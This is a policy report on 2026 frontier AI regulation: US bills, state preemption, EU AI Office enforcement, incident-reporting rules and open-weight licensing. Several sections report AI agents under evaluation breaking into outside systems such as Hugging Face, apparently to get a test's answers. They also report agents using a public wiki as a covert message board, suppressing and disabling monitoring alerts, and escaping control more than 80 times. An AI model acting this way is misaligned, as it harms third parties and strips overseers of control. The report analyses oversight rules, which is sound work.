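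The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. These orders could apply to any developer above 10^26 operations, including a new company whose lack of revenue exempts it from most of the bill's duties.

Suppose a newly released model turns out to give novices help they could not find publicly with making a pathogen. If the developer is one of the very largest, it must already have a licensed verifier. Once the verifier concludes that the risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary.

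The Secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has another 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days.

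A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, so the two orders could keep the model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding. Disobeying could cost $10 million a day. The order also covers fine-tuned versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its output, unless the Secretary decides otherwise.

The bill uses "imminent" loosely. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. On a plain reading, the risk has to exist now, but nobody has to be planning an attack. The model in the example would probably pose such a risk as soon as people could use it. The definition also includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it would cover people who used a model to develop ransomware if the likely damage was large enough. California's definition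 seems to leave them out.

Anthropic's draft bill would leave a model available until a court blocked it. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluator. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

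Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the approach in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and that courts can act quickly in emergencies, as they already do with workplace dangers. He also accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that some mistakes with frontier models cannot be undone, so officials should take a model down first and argue afterwards.

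Mowshowitz has the better argument about the first few days. A judge who has never seen a biosecurity test could not responsibly assess one overnight, and copying the model's answers takes minutes. Cimino's concern grows stronger over the following weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order before the final one only on constitutional grounds. They could overturn the final order only if the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. A Secretary with a grudge could keep a rival's product off the market for more than a month on preliminary evidence. A better design would let the Secretary act at once but require a court to confirm the order within a week or two.

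The FRONTIER Act would also restrain officials, who could act only under the Act when limiting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any order issued on that ground outside the Act. It is hard to judge whether this rule would have prevented the June suspension, because the government never published its reasons. A future administration could cite espionage or foreign competition instead, and the rule might then not apply.

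### Overriding state laws

All four federal proposals would displace some state law, which has caused as much argument as the power to block models. In its National Policy Framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to avoid a patchwork of rules, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The patchwork argument is weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws already work as a rough national standard.

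The June draft, which reached furthest, would have overridden any state law aimed specifically at developing AI models, including California's AB 2013 on training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the existing floor under state legislation into a ceiling.

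The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower, covering disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting only where these concern catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the override's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. AB 2013 would probably survive too, since it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. Carson's organisation, ARI, was less satisfied and published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

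But the June override would have expired after three years, while the FRONTIER Act's has no end date. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how well the federal rules would keep up with the technology. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year, which no state does now. The same official could raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training made it possible to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither the department nor the states could extend the disclosure and audit duties to them.

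The FRONTIER Act would also change which developers are covered. Its heavier duties would apply to those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue of more than $50 million. A start-up that had spent $2 billion and earned $60 million would have to publish a safety framework, which it would not have to do under California's revenue test. An established company that earned $600 million a year but had spent only $800 million on AI would no longer have to publish one. Large developers would also need an annual outside audit, which no state except Illinois will require. Residents of California and New York would therefore probably gain from the exchange, judging by the content of the rules.

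The bill may leave states free to ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill does appear to rule out a state licence, because its audit clause covers approvals that a developer must get before release. Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

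Anthropic's draft is also hard to reconcile with its earlier position. In June, the company asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Its October draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will make clearer that states keep a role in evaluator standards and in a laboratory's ability to shut a model down.

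### Voluntary testing

Governments already test some models before release, but only with the developer's consent. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. According to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all work with CAISI voluntarily.

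President Trump signed an order in early June 2026 establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and the White House followed it with a framework in August. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic came within two weeks of the order, so the government imposed a compulsory halt before voluntary review could have become established.

Voluntary tests have advantages. Companies may share more with testers who cannot punish them, and officials learn how to test before a law depends on their skill. Companies also avoid a queue, since they can release a model on the planned day even if the testers have not finished.

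That is also its main weakness, because a company can decline, give testers too little time or ignore the result. The companies most willing to take part are probably not the ones whose models most need testing. Klobuchar wants any Senate agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Stan reports that the negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. Compulsory access would prevent refusals without giving officials a veto, and it seems sensible even for people who oppose licensing.

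### Medicines and aircraft

Supporters of licensing often point to medicines and aircraft, which companies cannot sell in most countries without official approval. AI models do resemble these products in that the public can't judge them, the maker knows far more about them than anyone else, and a bad one can kill many people before anyone understands why.

An approval rule for AI might also push companies to invest in tests that they now have little commercial reason to develop. American drug companies seldom ran rigorous trials of whether their products worked until Congress made proof of effectiveness a condition of approval in 1962, and that requirement helped to create the science of drug trials. This history answers the common objection that tests of AI models are too immature to support a licence.

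The comparison with drug approval is weaker on what tests can show. A drug company asks to sell one substance for stated conditions at stated doses, and researchers can count how many patients recover. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses and changes every few months. People may also try to make it dangerous, a problem that drug trials do not have to account for.

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure in a large airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone could not prove this, because 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers instead work out how often each part fails and how the failures combine. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, so an AI regulator would have to rely on direct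 tests, which can rule out common faults but not rare ones.

Approval can also fail when the regulator depends on the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the agency then grounded the aircraft. Aviation regulators therefore need the power to ground an aircraft as well as the power to approve it.

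The analogy with drug approval works best for a narrow licence. An authority could require approval only for models that reach a set level on tests of specific dangers, such as help with making pathogens. Officials would then judge a model for a stated hazard, much as drug regulators judge a drug for a stated condition, and most models would not need approval.

### Delay, capture and irreversible harm

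Opponents of advance approval worry first about delay. China's experience gives them some support, since even the government's own figure for a filing is two months. How much the delay matters depends on the harm the review might prevent. Suppose a new model is worth $5 million a day to its users and a review takes 30 days, so the delay costs $150 million. A review that always caught the danger would be worthwhile if an unreviewed release had at least a 15% chance of leading to a $1 billion cyberattack. For a pandemic costing $10 trillion, a chance of about 1 in 67,000 would be enough.

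These figures are only illustrative, but they show why reasonable people disagree so sharply. Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 67,000 with current tests. Someone who thinks first about ordinary cyberattacks will find a month's delay absurd, while someone who thinks first about pandemics will consider it a small sacrifice. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would face the same problem, because they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

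The weakness of tests is a stronger argument against fixed rules than against oversight. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification, and Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, both favour the FRONTIER Act because it licenses verifiers and keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Their reasoning is persuasive on how to test models, but it doesn't settle who should get the benefit of the doubt when tests are inconclusive.

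Freedman also wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but the bill does less to ensure this than its supporters suggest. A verifier could lose its licence for approving inadequate safeguards, yet almost no victim could successfully sue it. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would insure a verifier against liability for a pandemic. But a small verifier that earned most of its income from one developer might fear losing that client more than losing its licence.

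David Sacks worries that rules will favour rich companies, a form of regulatory capture. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by requiring a licensed verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, objected to the June draft's audits because they could expose trade secrets.

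Another concern is that large companies will weaken the rules meant for them. Anthropic's draft would let auditors certify themselves and accept payment from the developers they check, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Licensing auditors would reduce this risk but not remove it, because developers would still choose among them. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that every large developer contributes to.

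Irreversible harm remains the best argument for acting before release. A stop order works well while the developer still controls the model and can switch it off within minutes, but it can't recover instructions for a pathogen that someone has already saved. For the few dangers of this kind, a narrow licence would protect people better than any of the four federal proposals, provided the tests were good enough to identify the models that needed one. For most other faults, compulsory testing and a quick stop order would cause much less delay than a licence.

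## Incident reports, investigations and penalties

A power to stop a dangerous model is useful only if officials hear about the danger in time. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, so the EU and the American states require developers to report certain incidents. The first serious test of these rules came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were evaluating broke into other organisations' computers.

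### What developers must report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Code of Practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each type of harm. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

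California's SB 53 uses a narrower category, the "critical safety incident". It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and theft of the model weights or loss of control of the model if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's list of incidents is similar, but from January 2027 developers there will have only 72 hours to report them.

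| What happened | EU deadline, under the Code | Reportable in California (15 days) and New York (72 hours)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | If the harm is catastrophic |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | If thieves take the weights and someone is hurt, or the harm is catastrophic |
| Death | 10 days | If it results from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk |
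| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Injuries with the same causes, or catastrophic damage |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | No separate category | If it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

If a developer learns that its agents have broken into a hospital's computers, the Code requires a first report within five days. New York would require one within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but only if the break-in had injured someone or caused a catastrophe. Neither state would require a report if the agents had only copied files.

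The July break-in at Hugging Face fell into this gap. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The attack was serious, but there are no reports of injuries or of damage close to $1 billion. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack.

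### Incidents that developers miss

All these deadlines start when the developer finds out about an incident, which favours developers that monitor their models badly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were escaping.

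Developers often rely on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one agent's record is very different from raising an alarm in time across millions of them. A shorter deadline would not have helped with the July attack, but a duty to monitor high-risk tests while they run might have.

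Outsiders also can't easily check whether a report was prompt. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recalls"; Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it was filed, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the incident for weeks. The Commission could publish the dates of discovery and reporting without helping attackers.

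### Whether EU law applies before release

Küsters concludes that the July attack probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because it happened during a test and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but in the Act that phrase means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape from a sandbox is hard to describe that way.

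The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, takes the opposite view. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that the agents ran on experimental versions with fewer safeguards, but the Commission treats all versions from the same main training run as one model, which weakens that reply. OpenAI also seems to have accepted that it had to tell the EU, since Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the break-in under the Act.

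The wording of Article 55 also helps the Commission, because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

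The Commission's case looks fairly strong for a model already on the market, including its experimental versions. It is much weaker for a new model that escapes before release, and weakest if the developer then abandons that model. This gap is a problem because developers often test new models with their safeguards removed. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and it may take years. The EU could close the gap sooner by amending the research exemption so that it no longer covers a test once the model has entered someone else's system.

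### Internal use in California

California's law applies from the start of training, whether or not the model is released. A large developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every quarter.

These summaries could warn officials about a model the public has never seen, which no EU notice is certain to do. But they are slow, since a summary covering July to September might not arrive until October. They also cover only catastrophic risk, so a company could leave out dozens of smaller escapes that suggested a larger one was coming.

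OpenAI said in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone. This is closer to California's definition of a critical safety incident than the July attack was, because the definition includes deceiving a developer to avoid its controls. OpenAI would have had to report it if the agents' behaviour was deceptive and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of incidents, which will at least give a count.

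### The EU's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the following measures for general-purpose models, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. It can request documents and information under Article 91.
2. It can evaluate a model under Article 92 if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or to the source code.
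3. It can require corrective measures under Article 93, such as complying with a neglected duty or adding safeguards.
4. Under the same article, it can require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% limit to those failures and to false or misleading answers.

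The Commission doesn't have to use these measures in order, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice. Before requiring corrective measures, the Commission can hold a more structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. If the Commission makes those commitments binding, it can close the matter without finding that the provider broke the law. Binding commitments could lead to safer testing much sooner than a contested fine, although a vague commitment would let the company escape serious consequences.

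### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was more complicated than its title suggests. It contained two groups of questions.

The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies prevented people or an AI from stealing their models, including through physical security. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.

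The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests about copyright.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients of either set of requests, and said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the summer's best-known incidents, received requests in August.

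dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had entered three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

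In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. According to Uuk's summary, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The first question suggests that officials still had no reliable count of incidents after three months of contact.

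According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc reports that, officially, it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. It had not announced a model evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

This is slow compared with AI development but normal for the Commission. Christoph compares it with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the act's main duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. It first fined X, €120 million, in December 2025, two years after the case began. A similar timetable would put the first fine for the summer incidents in late 2028, when the models involved would be long out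 of date. Interim commitments on how companies isolate and monitor their tests would be more useful than a large fine that late.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all the new posts went to those two teams, they would have only 110 people between them.

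Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The office's work has also grown. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the summer's amendments made the Commission the only supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and of many AI products whose provider also developed the underlying model.

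The office has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser. Cornelißen reports that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The staffing figures support this, because at least 30 models are above the systemic-risk threshold and the safety team has little more than one person per model. If the team focused on eight companies, it would have almost five people for each, enough to read a model report properly but probably not to repeat its main tests.

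Regulators can focus on a few companies without limiting enforcement to a few risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned in Euronews (2026) against devoting enforcement solely to cyberattacks and loss of control, because risks to fundamental rights get fewer headlines. Her warning is fair, but regulators should still deal first with a company whose agents have repeatedly broken into other people's computers.

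The office also faces political pressure. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Almost all the companies the office would investigate first are American, so more staff alone may not make it bolder.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack and the company's safety practices. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

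The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53. The choice makes sense because the two older laws have no compute threshold or minimum number of deaths. They also let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties.

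The claim about misleading statements seems easier to prove than the public nuisance claim. Bonta has to show that OpenAI's assurances about secure testing were likely to mislead people, and the company's records will be strong evidence either way. A public nuisance has to interfere with a right that a whole community shares, and the July attack mainly harmed one company. In the complaint, Bonta therefore stresses the continuing danger to anyone with an internet-connected computer. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, notably against former makers of lead paint, but a claim based on the risk from future experiments would extend them further.

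OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Boone, it also cites the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July. The first point has some merit, since Anthropic's models also entered outside systems. But if Bonta can prove that OpenAI made misleading statements, other companies' failures would not excuse them.

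The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. Counting every misleading statement or every customer who saw one could produce a far larger sum. California courts counted individual marketing materials when they approved a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and that could cost the company more than the penalties.

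The case also shows why the EU's power under the AI Act to impose fines for incomplete answers alone is useful. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The office had to go to court to press for more.

Others have also used general consumer law. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, and 15 states have jointly demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including access to an Australian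 government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the groups may struggle to reach trial.

SB 53 remains largely untested. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that in September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a second breach, for failing to publish promised risk assessments, including on loss of control. When the group made its first complaint, in February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 since.

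### How the penalties compare

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China, 2022 algorithm rules | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |

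For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million in the EU and $1 million for a single violation in California. A company of that size might rationally accept California's fine if complying would delay a major release by a week. It would probably still worry about the publicity and about how a finding against it would affect later lawsuits.

China's fines are even smaller, but its officials rely mainly on the power to shut a service down. Under the Interim Measures, if no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism and order a provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also order that foreign services that break the rules be blocked. Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file an algorithm and then ignores an order to do so can be fined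 between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

Officials use these powers widely. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, including missing filings, had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products. For a start-up whose only product is a chatbot, a month's suspension would do far more harm than a $14,000 fine. These sanctions give companies a strong reason to file before launch, but no reason to report a model's escape from an internal test, because the filing rules cover only public services.

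### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside management who know about an incident that a developer has missed or kept quiet. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

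The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is who qualifies for them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final law protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester at OpenAI would qualify. An outside contractor would not, and an engineer who maintained the test servers and noticed strange traffic might not. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting something that looked illegal, but the July attack showed that an incident can be alarming without clearly breaking SB 53.

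The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers more people, including contractors and former staff as well as employees. People who work with a provider can report possible violations securely through the AI Office's online tool, and the office promises to keep their reports confidential. But most of the relevant staff work in California, where a European directive is unlikely to help someone whose employer has dismissed them. Extending California's protection to everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, would help them more and cost developers very little.

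## How the rules apply to open-weight models

Many of the duties described so far are written for developers that still control their models. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control, because anyone can then copy, change and run the model independently. The EU exempts some developers of open models from part of the paperwork, China regulates whoever runs the model as a public service, and the American state laws treat open and closed models almost the same.

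### The EU exemption

Under the AI Act, the provider of a qualifying open-source model doesn't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for downstream developers (Article 53). A provider based outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there (Article 54). All qualifying providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

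The European Commission's guidelines (2025) explain the difference on the grounds that published weights, architecture and instructions already make a model fairly transparent, but reveal little about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. This reasoning is only partly convincing. Anyone can count an open model's parameters exactly, while under the Code of Practice a closed model's customers get only a range. But the weights don't show how much energy training used, how the developer filtered the data or what it did about bias.

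To qualify for the exemption, a provider has to meet three conditions:

- **Licence.** Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence can require attribution and can make people redistribute the model on the same terms. It can't limit the model to research or non-commercial use, ban redistribution, or make companies with many users get a separate licence.
- **Payment.** The provider can't charge for the model, even indirectly. Offering it only on a website that charges or shows advertisements counts as charging, as does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data serve only the model's security. Optional paid extras, such as support or a premium version, are acceptable.
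- **Published information.** The provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This includes its inputs and outputs, its abilities and limits, and what a company needs to build it into a product.

The guidelines allow a provider to verify users' identities for safety reasons, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. They also allow it to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and objective.

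Some developers don't need the exemption because the Act doesn't apply to them. A free release counts as placing a model on the market only if it is part of a commercial activity. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, says individual hobbyists are unlikely to meet this condition. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research. A start-up that gives away its weights to attract customers is probably acting commercially, but exactly what counts as commercial activity is unsettled.

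### Testing real licences

Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, should easily meet the exemption's licence condition. It lets people use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose, and its main conditions concern attribution and notices. According to the Hugging Face guide, Apache 2.0 should qualify, and the open model OLMo 2 is exempt. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 286 used either Apache 2.0 or the similar MIT licence.

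Meta's licence for Llama 3 does not qualify for the open-source exemption. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, and under the Commission's guidelines this kind of threshold disqualifies a licence. A licence must give everyone the same freedom, so it doesn't matter that the clause affects only a handful of companies. The guide also lists the smallest Llama 3 model as not exempt.

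OpenRAIL-M, a licence with a list of forbidden uses, is a harder case. Its ban on exploiting children looks like a proportionate safety term, but the ban on giving medical advice is much broader, since it would stop a hospital from building a carefully tested assistant. A developer that uses this licence can't be sure it qualifies for the exemption until the Commission or a court decides how much restriction is proportionate.

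Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy that the model cards don't mention. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache's broad permissions are incompatible with such a policy. If so, the policy probably doesn't disqualify Alibaba from the exemption, but only because it probably isn't binding.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

No part of the exemption applies to a model with systemic risk. Its provider has all four ordinary duties and the safety duties in Article 55, and must appoint a representative if it is outside the EU. The exemption exists because openness provides transparency, but publishing the weights doesn't make a model less dangerous or reveal to the AI Office what the developer found when it tested whether the model could help someone attack a water system.

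Many capable open-weight models can stay below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations because they use only some of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A model with the same number of active parameters would need about 45 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and 450 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. In August 2025 the Hugging Face guide could give no example of a model that had both a qualifying licence and systemic risk.

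A provider whose model is above the threshold can regain the exemption if it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk and the model meets the three conditions. It will then need only the copyright policy and the training summary.

### China regulates the host

China's filing requirement covers public services, which include a public chatbot built on a model but not the model's weights themselves. A Sabio guide updated in August 2026 lists no filing route for publishing weights. A Chinese developer can therefore apparently release a model for download without filing it, as long as it doesn't also offer a public service.

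Each company that runs a downloaded open model on its own servers to offer a public service needs its own full filing, even if the original developer has filed its own service. Companies that call the developer's filed service instead normally need only the lighter registration.

Checking each host makes sense because a company that runs its own copy can alter the weights and choose its own filters, so the developer's test results may not apply to the version the public uses. But each review also covers the training data, which the host may know very little about. The rules therefore give small companies a reason to rent a filed model instead of hosting an open one, even though Chinese developers publish many of the best open models.

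The Interim Measures also do little about dangerous abilities in published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing for unexpected behaviour. A model good at writing malware could be downloaded worldwide from a Chinese website without going through the filing process. China's planned national AI law would be an obvious place to address this.

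### The American states and South Korea

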